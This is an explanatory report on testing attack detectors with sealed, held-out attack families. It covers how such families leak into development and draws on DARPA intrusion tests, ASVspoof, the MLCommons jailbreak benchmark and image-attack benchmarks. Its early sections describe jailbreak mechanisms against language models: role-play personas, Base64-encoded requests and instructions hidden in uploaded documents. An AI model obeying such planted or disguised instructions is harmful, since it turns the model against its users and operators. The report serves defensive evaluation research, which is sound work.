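# Sealed held-out attack families in safety research: keeping the confirmation test out of training and model selection

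## What a held-out attack family is, and the ways it leaks into development

A held-out attack family is a group of attacks that researchers keep out of a defence's development so that they can later test the defence on a method of attack that is new to it. The practice comes from computer security and machine learning, and researchers now also use it for large language models. Many defences learn from examples: researchers gather known attacks and harmless inputs, then train a program to tell them apart. Because attackers keep devising new methods, a high score on known attacks is weak evidence that the defence also works on unfamiliar ones.

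Testing that claim requires attacks that work differently from the ones used in development. If the test attacks have influenced any decision about the defence, even one that didn't change the training data, the score no longer shows how the defence handles a new kind of attack.

### Attacks, mechanisms and families

Suppose a company runs a customer assistant built on a language model. The assistant answers questions and reads documents that customers upload. Its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests, and some people try to get around the refusals. An attack here is an input written to make the model do something its developer or operator forbids. A team at the company wants a detector, a program that scores each incoming text higher the more it resembles an attack.

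The team knows of three kinds of attack. In role-play, a user asks the model to speak as a character who has no rules. In encoding, a user writes a forbidden request in Base64, which represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols, and asks the model to decode and answer it. In the third kind, someone hides an instruction in a document, such as in white type at the foot of a CV, and the model obeys it while summarising the CV for someone else.

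These attacks succeed for different reasons, which we call their mechanisms. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies role-play under "competing objectives" because the attacker makes the model's goal of following instructions conflict with its safety goals. It classifies encoding under "mismatched generalization" because the model can understand the input but its safety training didn't cover it. Planted instructions, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection, work because a language model receives data and commands through the same channel. Whoever controls the document can therefore give the model commands, and the victim is often the user.

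An attack family is a set of attacks or perturbations that succeed by the same mechanism, even if they differ in wording, surface form or the topic of the forbidden request. (A perturbation is a change to an ordinary input, such as noise added to a photograph.) In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test suite from an industry consortium, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) separate the attack from the hazard (the harm that could result) and note that the same mechanism can be used for any hazard. Role-play prompts about weapons and role-play prompts about fraud therefore belong to one family.

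Deciding which family an attack belongs to takes judgement, because real attacks can mix mechanisms. Maple and colleagues assign each attack to one category by its dominant mechanism, and *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) likewise sorts jailbreaks, attacks meant to circumvent a model's restrictions, into seven families by primary mechanism. But an attacker can plant an instruction in a document and write it in Base64. If the team counts such hybrids as planted instructions, a detector that has only learnt to spot Base64 will appear to handle planted instructions in general. It is safer to count the hybrids separately. Researchers may also disagree about whether Base64 and Morse code are two families or one, and a claim about "unseen families" means much less if they count as two.

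Paraphrasing an attack does not create a new family. Suppose the team has a language model reword its role-play prompts a thousand times. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) gives a recipe for this that keeps the attack's intent, varies synonyms, sentence order and framing, and avoids the original's trigger words. The results are a good test of whether a detector relies on particular words. But each rewording still works by giving the model a persona, so a detector that had learnt anything general about role-play ought to catch it. Changing the harmful request doesn't create a new family either. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) assembles an attack set from 850 distinct harmful requests under one common attack construction, so the subject varies widely while the basic method stays the same.

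Family labels can also mislead. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) names its families after attack tools and papers, including PLeak and PromptFuzz. These names identify where the prompts came from, but someone still has to check whether two tools exploit different weaknesses.

The team chooses role-play and encoding as its development families, which it may use to fit the detector, select a model and set thresholds. Planted instructions are the sealed family, which the team leaves out of every development decision and opens only for the confirmation test.

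### From fitting to confirmation

The detector is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes a text. Fitting the detector means setting its parameters from data, in this case a few thousand role-play and encoding prompts mixed with ordinary customer messages.

A team fits several candidate models, varying the layer that supplies the activations, the hyperparameters (settings chosen before fitting, such as the learning rate) and the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Model selection is the choice among these candidates, which may also differ in architecture, prompt and stopping point. The team makes this choice using a validation set, a portion of the development data that it left out of fitting.

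The winning candidate produces only scores, so somebody must pick a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm or passes the text to a human or a stronger model. Picking the threshold is also a development decision. Lowering it can raise recall, the share of attacks flagged, and the false positive rate, the share of benign inputs flagged, but never lowers either. The company will tolerate false alarms on 1% of benign inputs, so the team sets the threshold at the score that 1% of benign validation inputs exceed.

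Papers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random benign input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUC can hide low recall at a low false positive rate. Suppose 10 of 100 attacks outscore every benign input, while the other 90 outscore nine-tenths of the benign inputs and fall below the rest. The AUC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. But at a false positive rate of 1%, recall is only 10%, because the threshold falls among the top tenth of benign inputs, which all score higher than those 90 attacks.

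Even when recall is excellent, a detector's usefulness depends on how rare attacks are. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that catches 99% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. With one attack per hundred benign inputs, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones.

Confirmation, the last stage, tests a claim that researchers fixed in advance, using data that played no part in forming it. For example, the team writes down that its detector, at its chosen threshold, will flag at least 80% of planted instructions and no more than 1% of ordinary documents. A preregistration is a dated record of this kind, made before anyone sees the data, that covers hypotheses, measures, thresholds and analysis. If the team also fixes the model, threshold, prompts and analysis code beforehand, and can prove that none of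 them has changed, the run is a frozen evaluation.

The benign examples in the test need as much care as the attacks. The sealed attacks are instructions planted in long documents, while the development attacks were short chat messages. If the team compared planted documents with benign chat, the detector could score well by telling documents from chat. The team has to compare them with documents that contain no attack. It may use other ordinary documents during development, since these contain no information about how the sealed attacks work.

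### Random examples, a whole dataset, a whole mechanism

Researchers describe quite different tests as "held-out", and the differences decide what a good result is worth.

With a random split, the team shuffles all its prompts and reserves a fifth for testing, so every family appears in both the training and test sets. A good score supports the claim that the detector recognises further examples of the attacks it was built on. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes the result of such a split as a ceiling that measures how well the detector fits the collection. A good score may not support even that limited claim if prompts share a template. Shuffling twenty such prompts will usually put some in training and some in the test, and Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, count both duplicates and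 dependence between training and test samples as leakage. The team would do better to keep all prompts from one template in the same set.

Withholding a dataset means developing on some collections and testing on another that different people compiled. This supports a claim about transfer to another source, with its own phrasing, formatting and labelling habits. Whether it also supports a claim about new mechanisms depends on what the collections contain. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that the standard prompt-injection datasets cover different parts of the problem. For example, deepset contains injections as standalone prompts, while BIPIA contains instructions inside host documents. Withholding BIPIA therefore withholds a mechanism if no other collection used in development contains similar attacks. Withholding one of two role-play collections doesn't, because the other still exposes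 development to role-play attacks. When both the source and the mechanism change, either could cause a drop in the score.

To withhold a mechanism, the team removes every attack in the family from every collection, however the files are labeled. Only this split tests whether a detector can catch a kind of attack it was built without. Kapoor and Narayanan require the test set to come from the distribution that the scientific claim is about, so the sample size depends on the claim. A thousand planted documents are a decent sample for a claim about planted instructions, but they are a sample of one for a claim about unseen attack families in general. More documents will make the estimate of recall on planted instructions more precise, but they won't add a second family.

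### How a sealed family influences development

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and what it predicts, caused by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. It usually inflates the model's score. Arp and colleagues use "test snooping" for any experiment on the test set before the final evaluation, including preparatory work to find useful features. A sealed family can leak in these ways and in several others that don't involve a data file.

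The most obvious leak is through training examples. The team downloads a public collection labelled "role-play", and forty of its entries turn out to belong to the sealed family, documents with planted instructions. Searching for exact copies of the sealed attacks won't find them all, because, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes, string matching misses paraphrased test items. If the team starts from somebody else's released detector, it also inherits that detector's training data.

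Pretraining data are harder to deal with. The detector's underlying language model learnt from a vast body of text before the team used it, and that text may well include blog posts that print planted-instruction attacks in full. *Escalate or Close* (2026) observes that providers do not document pretraining completely. Holding out a family from a pretrained model therefore tests the effect of fitting the detector to the known families, but does not establish whether the held-out family is new to the model.

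Choosing hyperparameters can leak the sealed family into development even when its examples stay out of fitting. If the team fits twenty detectors with different learning rates and keeps the one that catches the most planted instructions, it has used the sealed results to select a detector, and the best of twenty noisy scores will tend to be too high. The same problem arises if layer 18 does best on the development families but the team publishes layer 24 because it does best on planted instructions. Early stopping, where researchers halt fitting before the model starts to memorise its examples, can also leak the sealed family. If the team halts when recall on planted instructions peaks, it has used that family to choose among successive versions of one detector.

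When the detector is a language model with written instructions for judging each text, the held-out family can leak through the prompt. For example, after the detector misses an attack from that family, someone on the team might add the line "also look for commands inside attached documents". This is perhaps the most direct leak, since the added line describes the sealed mechanism in words. The edit is easy to make and leaves little trace, so *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) has researchers disclose how many versions of a prompt they explored and which models they tried during development.

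The held-out family leaks into development when the team lowers the detection threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 because most planted instructions score between the two. Arp and colleagues classify calibrating a threshold on test data as biased parameter selection. This leak does not affect the AUC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold. A paper can therefore report a sound AUC beside a recall that nobody could have obtained before seeing the test data. By contrast, *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, uses validation data to fix the thresholds of the detectors it trains before it runs any stress tests.

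Dropping bad seeds is easy to excuse because some runs really do fail. Suppose a team trains the same detector with ten seeds, two of them do badly on planted instructions, and the team reports the average of the other eight, calling the two "failed runs". A rule for excluding runs is harmless if the team wrote it beforehand and it refers only to the development data, such as a rule that excludes any run whose classifier never learnt to separate its own training examples.

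The last channel is a researcher's memory. One member of the team recalls from an earlier project that layer 24 worked well on planted instructions, and suggests starting there. Arp and colleagues describe the same problem with ageing public datasets: everyone in a field comes to know their properties, and researchers build lessons from earlier results into new methods. File permissions and access logs cannot detect this, because an attack family that the field has studied for years can shape the design even if it is absent from every file the team touches.

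### Rotating the families, or opening one once

To get more from a few families, researchers often use leave-one-family-out, repeating training with each family withheld in turn and testing on the withheld one. With role-play, encoding and planted instructions, the team would fit three detectors, each on two families, and obtain three scores. Each round should withhold the family from every step of development. In *Escalate or Close*, training, recalibration (the step that adjusts a model's raw scores) and every threshold use only benign traffic and the remaining families. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* also withholds benign sessions that came from the same computers as the withheld attacks.

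Each family is used for testing in one round and for training in the others, and the researchers see all the scores. This is harmless if they run the procedure once on a settled design. But if they look at the three scores, switch to another layer and repeat the procedure, all three families have influenced the choice of layer, even though each detector is still tested on a family it wasn't trained on. The scores also come from three different detectors, none of which the company will deploy, so they describe the procedure for building detectors more than any finished product.

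Leave-one-family-out is a sensible tool for development. The team can fit on role-play attacks and test on encoding attacks, then swap the two, and choose the layer that transfers best in both directions. The team can then test on planted instructions, which have stayed sealed, to see whether a design chosen for transfer between two families also transfers to a third.

Once anyone has seen the results on a sealed family, that family is permanently spent and can be used only for development.

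Suppose recall is 62%, against the preregistered 80%. This result is confirmatory, and the claim has failed. The team then notices that nearly all the misses are in documents of more than ten pages. This finding is exploratory. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) describes exploratory work as proceeding without a set hypothesis and finding questions for confirmatory work to answer. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) uses a narrower label, "post hoc", for any reading that researchers choose after seeing the results it concerns, even if the data came from a confirmatory test. The pattern may be real, but presenting it as something the team had predicted would make readers too confident. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) stresses that this happens whether or not the researchers intend it.

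To check the pattern, the team needs new planted documents, both long and short. If it first retrains the detector on the family it has already unsealed, a good score on those documents will show that the detector recognises planted instructions after training on examples of them. To support a new claim about unseen mechanisms, the team would need a different family that is still sealed.

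## Competitions in which the organisers keep the unseen attacks

The team in the example keeps its own sealed family, so outsiders have to trust that nobody looked at it early. In a competition, an organiser with no competing detector keeps the unseen attacks. The organiser gives every participant the same development attacks, then scores the finished detectors on a test that also includes the unseen ones. Computer security researchers were already doing this in the 1990s.

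### DARPA's intrusion detection tests of 1998 and 1999

An intrusion detection system watches network traffic, or a computer's own logs, for signs of a break-in. In 1998 DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored MIT Lincoln Laboratory to compare such systems. Recording a real network would have exposed private messages, so the laboratory built an isolated network like that of a small Air Force base, used software to simulate hundreds of users, and attacked the machines on it.

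In the evaluation that Lippmann, Fried and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of traffic in which the laboratory had labelled the attacks. They then received two weeks of unlabelled traffic and sent back lists of suspected attacks. The test traffic contained attack types that were absent from the training traffic, including four that the laboratory had invented for the test. This seal was weaker than withholding the attacks themselves, because the groups had the attacks on their own disks and lacked only their locations and types.

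At 10 false alarms a day, the two best systems in each category caught an average of 63% to 93% of the old attacks, depending on the category. The network carried roughly 66,000 normal sessions a day, so 10 false alarms is a false positive rate of about 0.015%.

Detection of new attacks fell below 25% for denial-of-service attacks, which disrupt a machine or service, and for remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider without an account gets into a machine. But the systems did about as well on new attacks as on old ones for probes, which scan a network for weaknesses, and for user-to-root attacks, in which someone with an ordinary account takes full control. The test contained only 120 attacks altogether, so a moderate drop in the last two categories could have gone unnoticed.

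The systems predictably caught the new probes, which used the same protocols and services as the old ones. The new user-to-root attacks exploited different weaknesses from the training attacks and would count as new mechanisms under this report's definition. Many of them still ended in the same way, with the attacker opening a command line with full privileges, whose prompt was visible in the traffic. A system that had learnt to look for that prompt could catch the attack without recognising how the attacker had got in. An attack can therefore use a new mechanism and still leave familiar evidence, so a good score on such an attack is little indication of how well a system would detect attacks that leave unfamiliar evidence too.

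Small changes could also make old attacks hard to detect. Most systems missed a version of one training attack that differed only in file size.

The 1999 evaluation put more weight on new attacks. Eight groups took part, and the laboratory added Windows NT machines, stealthier versions of old attacks and a larger set of new ones. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, report that the average detection rate was 72% for old attacks in their ordinary form and 19% for new attacks, again at no more than 10 false alarms a day. No system detected any instance of 10 of the 58 attack types.

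The 19% is probably an overestimate. The laboratory scored each system only on attacks that its builders had designed it to detect. It then used the best system in each attack category, at the threshold that caught the most attacks in the test data while staying within the false-alarm limit. Nobody could have known beforehand which system or threshold to pick. This selection inflates the figure for old attacks too, so it doesn't explain the gap between the two figures.

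A more serious worry is that the new attacks may have been harder to detect, though this seems not to be the main reason the systems missed the Windows NT attacks. A later analysis, which Lippmann and colleagues cite, found that rules written for the individual attacks could detect all but two of them in the available logs, with far fewer than 10 false alarms a day. The participants had little experience with Windows NT and had no rules for it. The systems missed other attacks because they did not monitor the protocols those attacks used, and better training on old attacks would not have fixed that.

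Participants had access to a few of the new attacks during development. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, one of the three training weeks contained a selection of the 1998 attacks and several new ones, mainly to show participants how to report what they found. "New" therefore meant added since the 1998 evaluation, not necessarily withheld from participants.

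The laboratory released the data afterwards, and by the time of the second report more than 90 sites had downloaded all or part of the 1998 collection. Mahoney, in *A Machine Learning Approach to Detecting Attacks by Identifying Anomalies in Network Traffic*, later reported that his best system detected 75% of novel attacks by unauthorised users in the 1999 data, at 10 false alarms a day. Mahoney qualifies this result, and it isn't comparable with the 19%. It covers a different set of attacks, and it is the best score among several systems that he designed and tested himself on data already in circulation. The system was trained only on traffic without attacks, so the novel attacks played no part in fitting, but they could still influence his choice of design.

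### ASVspoof and the attack that the average hid

Speaker verification systems check whether a voice belongs to the person the caller claims to be. An attacker can try to fool them with speech synthesis, which turns text into speech in the victim's voice, or with voice conversion, which makes a recording of one person sound like another. In 2015 a group of speech researchers launched ASVspoof, a series of public challenges to build detectors for such fakes.

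Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues explain in *ASVspoof 2015* (2015) that earlier researchers had mostly trained and tested their detectors on fakes made by the same method, which exaggerated the detectors' performance. The organisers therefore used ten methods, S1 to S10. The training and development data included examples of the five "known" attacks, S1 to S5. The evaluation data included new examples of these, along with the five "unknown" attacks, S6 to S10, which appeared nowhere else. No speaker appeared in more than one of the three sets. As in the DARPA tests, participants received the evaluation files without labels and sent back scores.

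Each team could submit up to six systems but had to name one as its primary entry, and only primary entries counted towards the ranking. This stopped a team from entering six variants and keeping whichever did best. Of the 28 teams that requested the data, 16 submitted a primary entry.

The organisers measured performance by the equal error rate (EER). They set the threshold so that a detector accepted fakes as human at the same rate as it rejected genuine recordings, and reported that rate. An EER of 0% is perfect and 50% is chance. The organisers calculated the EER separately for each attack and ranked the teams by their average over all ten.

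On that average the best team, which the organisers called System A, had an error rate of 1.2%. That looks like a nearly solved problem, even with half the attacks unknown. Wu, Yamagishi and colleagues (2016), in *ASVspoof*, later published the results with S10 shown separately. Four of the sixteen entries are enough to show the pattern (equal error rates in per cent):

| System | Known attacks, S1–S5 | Unknown attacks, S6–S9 | S10 | Average of all ten |
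|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.408 | 0.394 | 8.490 | 1.211 |
| B | 0.008 | 0.009 | 19.571 | 1.965 |
| D | 0.003 | 0.003 | 26.142 | 2.617 |
| J | 0.025 | 0.033 | 40.708 | 4.097 |

System B made almost no errors on nine of the ten attacks, including four unseen ones, but failed badly on the tenth, S10. Each attack has a weight of one tenth, so System B's 19.571% error on S10 contributed 1.957 points to its average of 1.965%. System J was not far from chance on S10, yet its average error was only about 4%. For any system that did well on the other nine attacks, the average was little more than its S10 error divided by ten.

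The way the attacks generated speech may explain this. Eight of the ten, including S6 to S9, used the same vocoder, STRAIGHT, a program that rebuilds a sound wave from a compact description of its pitch and spectrum. S5 used another vocoder, and S10 used none because it joined short pieces of recorded speech. Every fake in the training data had therefore passed through a vocoder, and a detector that had learnt to recognise a vocoder's traces would catch S6 to S9 but miss S10. If the attacks are grouped by mechanism, arguably only S10 came from a new family, and the other four unknown attacks belonged to a known one.

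The organisers had deliberately chosen simple methods as the known attacks, and the unknown ones were generally more sophisticated, so the comparison may mix novelty with difficulty. But sophistication alone can't explain why S10 was hard to detect, because S6 to S9 were also among the more sophisticated attacks and most of the leading systems caught them as reliably as the known ones. Something about S10 in particular may still have made it hard, since in a separate listening study it was the only attack on which people did better than automatic detectors.

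S10 was also the most damaging of the ten attacks. In the organisers' own test, an unprotected speaker verification system had an equal error rate of 0.42% on ordinary speech and 45.79% under S10. The software used for S10 was also free to download. Wu and colleagues warned in their first report that fraudsters would probably concentrate on the most effective attacks, so the error rate on those attacks is a better measure of security than the average.

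The average also overstated how well the detectors would perform in use, because it gave each attack its own threshold. A deployed detector has to use one threshold, since the type of attack isn't known in advance. When the organisers pooled the scores for all ten attacks and calculated a single EER, it was on average 64.9% higher, in relative terms, than the original figure.

### Once the labels were public

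The organisers published the labelled database after the challenge, and other teams then tested new detectors on it. Wu and colleagues collected eleven such results in their 2016 review. The best detector used a different way of breaking sound into frequencies and a simple classifier, and cut the error on S10 to 1.065% and the average to 0.255%. Two others beat System A's average, at 0.900% and 1.080%, but neither made real progress on S10, where their errors were 8.185%, barely below System A's, and 10.7%. Several of the rest did much worse on S10, with errors of 28%, 33% and 51%.

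Public labels clearly didn't let everyone tune their way to a good score, but they do change what a good score means. Before the challenge, nobody outside the organising group could choose sound features for how well they detected S10. Afterwards anyone could, and the review cites the best new system as an example of research that had found features useful for detecting it. The review does not report which of the later teams used the evaluation labels when choosing their designs. The 1.065% therefore shows that S10 is detectable, but not that the same detector would have caught S10 unseen or would catch the next unfamiliar method.

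Published results from a held-out test can influence later model selection. One study in the review compared five classifiers and found that one broad type did better on the development set, while the other did better on the evaluation set, especially on the unknown attacks. A researcher who reads this and picks the second type has used S6 to S10 to select a model, even without opening any evaluation files. In another test, detectors were much less effective when they were trained on the ASVspoof 2015 data and tested on a different collection of spoofed speech, or the other way round.

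The organisers combined the scores of all sixteen entries, using the evaluation labels to set each entry's weight, to find the best result such a combination could achieve. The error fell to zero on the known attacks but was still about 5.2% on S10. Since even these weights could not reduce the S10 error further, the entries as a group probably lacked information needed to recognise S10.

Later editions changed the attacks. The 2017 challenge dealt with replay, in which someone plays a recording of the victim's voice to the system. The 2019 challenge covered synthesis, conversion and replay, using a larger and more varied database, and a later edition added strongly compressed deepfake speech. ASVspoof 5, in 2024, had one track solely for detecting fakes and another for verifying speakers when fakes are present. New editions give researchers fresh attacks, but a lower error rate from one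 edition to the next doesn't show that detectors have improved, because the test has changed too.

### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

Version 1.0 of the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark, from October 2026, tests language models with attacks held by a third party. It tests the models' own refusals, with no separate detector. The organisers send each model 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, first in plain form and then with jailbreak techniques applied. Maple and colleagues call the difference between the two rates of unsafe responses the Resilience Gap. Across eight models, the rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

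MLCommons chooses the models itself, mainly by number of downloads, instead of taking entries from developers. It runs them through a hosting company, so the prompts never go to the developers, which is stricter than the DARPA and ASVspoof arrangement. The first release covers only open-weight models because MLCommons can control who retains the prompts when testing them, whereas testing a closed model would mean sending the prompts to its owner.

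In this benchmark the attacks need tuning, because many jailbreak techniques have adjustable settings and the organisers wanted the most effective ones. They tried each technique with various settings on about 15 development prompts, roughly one for each kind of harm, and kept the settings that succeeded most often against three models. They left those prompts out of the benchmark. If they had tuned on the test prompts instead, they would have chosen settings that happened to work best on those prompts, which would have made every model look weaker than it is.

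Under the rules, a model cannot be tested if it was used to create or tune the attacks. An attack developed against a particular model should work unusually well on it, which would put that model at a disadvantage. The organisers also excluded the models used to judge the responses.

The exclusion failed once, when one attack used the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate its prompts and a compressed version of the same model was on the test panel under a slightly different name. The organisers noticed only after the test. They kept both the model and the attack, and estimated how much the overlap could have affected the model's result. Let R be the share of the model's responses under attack that the judge called unsafe. The suspect attack supplied about one eleventh of those responses. In the worst case, the judge called all of them unsafe, and removing them would lower the rate from R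 to (11R − 1)/10, a drop of (1 − R)/10. If R were 30%, the drop would be at most 7 percentage points. Maple and colleagues conclude that removing the attack would not change the model's grade.

That calculation removes one attack, but the other ten may also have suited the compressed model too well, because it was one of the three models on which the organisers chose the settings for all the attacks. The organisers acknowledge that its measured gap may be too high. In the next version, they plan to compare the underlying models, not just their names, before testing starts.

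MLCommons doesn't tell developers which techniques it used or which requests it combined them with. It also withholds the finished prompts, the code, and the models and instructions that make up the judge. It publishes the taxonomy of attack mechanisms, the scoring rules and the general procedure. The 264 requests come from a public practice set of about 12,000 prompts, so developers could have trained their models on the plain requests. MLCommons plans to draw requests from its hidden official set in future.

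MLCommons takes every technique in the benchmark from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions, so a developer can't train on the exact prompts but may well have trained on the same techniques. The benchmark therefore holds out examples, but nobody can say whether it holds out an attack family for any particular model. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. This could be because they were trained to recognise known jailbreaks, because they failed to understand the altered requests, or because the judge made errors, and the results don't show which.

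### The price of an outside organiser

When an outside organiser keeps the unseen attacks, participants can't drop an attack that spoils their results, lower a threshold after seeing what the detector missed, or decide afterwards which of several entries counts. They also all face the same attacks, so their scores are comparable.

Organisers vary in how independent they are from the developers whose systems they test. The ASVspoof organisers obtained their attacks from researchers in speech synthesis and voice conversion, which gave them some distance from the people building detectors. MLCommons is an industry consortium. A Google DeepMind employee co-wrote the benchmark report, and two of the eight models come from Google. Outsiders have to rely on the consortium's internal controls, though these ties don't show that anyone passed on prompts. MLCommons does offer authorised auditors access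 to the full records, and one member organisation has already reviewed how the consortium implemented the attacks.

Secrecy also makes the organiser's own mistakes harder to find. On a sample of responses that people had labelled, the MLCommons judge wrongly called 37.9% of the safe responses unsafe. At that error rate, it would have called at least 37.9% of the benchmark responses unsafe even if every model had behaved perfectly. The actual rates were 11.08% and 18.65%, so the sample's error rate can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, and readers don't know the correct one. They also can't make the kind of table that exposed S10, because MLCommons publishes results for each model and for each category of attack, but not for each model on each category. It has a fair reason for this, which is that it can't yet attach trustworthy margins of error to such detailed results.

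Competitions also tend to be small. Six groups took part in the first DARPA evaluation, eight in the second and sixteen in ASVspoof 2015, and the 1998 test included only research systems that DARPA had funded. MLCommons chooses the models itself, so it doesn't need to recruit participants, but it still lost two of its planned ten when the hosting company changed its offering. Results from so few systems may not represent the systems people use.

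Good attacks take a long time to make and soon become outdated. In 1998 the laboratory needed between a week and a month to build, test and document each one. Some of the MLCommons techniques are several years old, and the organisers could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers, partly because newer models may resist them better. Replacing old attacks solves this but makes progress harder to track. An earlier version of the benchmark found a gap of 19.8 points, and Maple and colleagues warn against reading the fall to 7.57 as an improvement in safety, since the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

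The organiser has to decide which attacks count as new, and that decision can determine the result. If the ASVspoof organisers had left out S10, System B's average error on unknown attacks would have been 0.009% instead of 3.922%. The detector would have seemed to handle unseen attacks almost perfectly, even with the test attacks sealed just as carefully.

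## Image classifiers tested on attacks they were not trained on

The ASVspoof organisers counted five attacks as unknown, but four of them used the same vocoder as most of the known ones. The organisers had no measure of how different an attack had to be to count as new. Researchers who study image classifiers, programs that label what a photograph shows, have worked on such measures since 2019. Images suit this work because an attack on an image is a numerical change. Researchers can set the size of the change, compare it with other changes and record how a network responds.

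### Training against small pixel changes

An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier mislabels it. Most research limits the size of the change. Under an L∞ limit of 8/255, the attacker may change every colour value, but none by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. An L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

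Attackers usually find such a change with projected gradient descent (PGD). They calculate which small change to the pixels would most increase the classifier's error, make it, and bring the picture back within the limit if the total change exceeds it. They repeat this, often dozens of times.

In adversarial training, the developer runs this attack during fitting and trains the classifier on the results. Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023), in *Not So Robust After All*, give the standard formula:

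min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the change made to the picture, ε the limit on that change, θ the classifier's parameters and L the loss, which measures the classifier's error. The inner part finds the most damaging change within the limit for each picture, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the error those changes cause. The classifier learns to resist changes within that limit, but it may or may not resist others.

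Garaev and colleagues tested networks on unfamiliar attacks using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained on L2 attacks labelled 91% of unaltered pictures correctly, 75% under an L2 attack of size 0.5, 54% under an L∞ attack of size 0.025 and 6% under an L∞ attack of size 0.25. The L2 and L∞ sizes aren't comparable, which weakens their conclusion that L∞ attacks are more dangerous. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 0.025 produces an L2 change of 0.025 × √3,072, or about 1.4, nearly three times the 0.5 in the L2 test. Changing each by 0.25 produces an L2 change of about 14. A network trained on L∞ attacks also fell to 5% under the L∞ attack of size 0.25, so unfamiliarity can't be the main reason the first network fell to 6%.

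The same comparison also makes one result look too good. Accuracy stayed at 91% under an L1 attack of size 0.5, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to 0.5. Any change within that limit also has an L2 size of at most 0.5, so the L2 attacker could also make it. Garaev and colleagues nevertheless count the result as resistance to an unseen attack.

### Snow, wood grain and other unforeseen attacks

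*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced attacks that don't fit these limits and collected them in a benchmark, ImageNet-UA. It uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Early versions introduced four attacks, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor, and tested them alongside older ones.

OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) introduced a measure called Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), which divides a network's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of networks trained against that attack, expressed as a percentage. A score near 100 means that the network does about as well as if its developers had known the attack. The division helps separate attacks that are unfamiliar to the network from attacks that are hard to resist even with training. To make attack strengths comparable, the researchers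 trained networks against each attack and recorded their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they started with a weak version of each attack and kept doubling its size until that accuracy fell below 40%.

In an early version, training on L2 attacks raised the average UAR over six other attacks from 14.0 to 50.7, with substantial gains on all of them except Fog. Training on L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice the computation and raised the average only to 50.9. When the researchers trained networks on increasingly large L∞ changes, robustness to L∞ attacks kept rising, but beyond a limit of about 8/255 the average on the other attacks fell, so testing only on L∞ attacks would have suggested that the defence was still improving.

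The latest version, from October 2023, has nineteen attacks. Each applies an effect to the picture, and PGD adjusts the effect's details to cause the most errors. Wood overlays rings like the grain of timber, Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons, and Elastic warps the picture. Kaufmann and colleagues chose eight core attacks for testing because they were diverse and worked on networks of different sizes. The other eleven are for tuning defences and fuller evaluations. The rules forbid defences from using the test attacks.

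The code for all nineteen attacks is public, so only that rule keeps the eight sealed. Four of the eight (JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor) were also in the earlier suite, so researchers had had years to study them. Fog was moved from the earlier test suite to the development group, which is the right place for an attack family that has already been used for testing.

The new measure, UA2, is the average accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength. Kaufmann and colleagues also checked whether people could still recognise the attacked pictures. Human raters labelled 95.4% of the originals correctly and 91.2% of the attacked ones, but only 80.2% under Glitch, which cuts a greyed picture into bands and shifts their colours. Unlike UAR, UA2 isn't divided by the accuracy that a network trained against the attack could achieve, so a low score may mean that an attack is unfamiliar or just that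 it is strong.

These are the accuracies, in per cent, of three versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network:

| Attack | No adversarial training | Trained on L∞ attacks | Trained on L2 attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
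| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Average (UA2) | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

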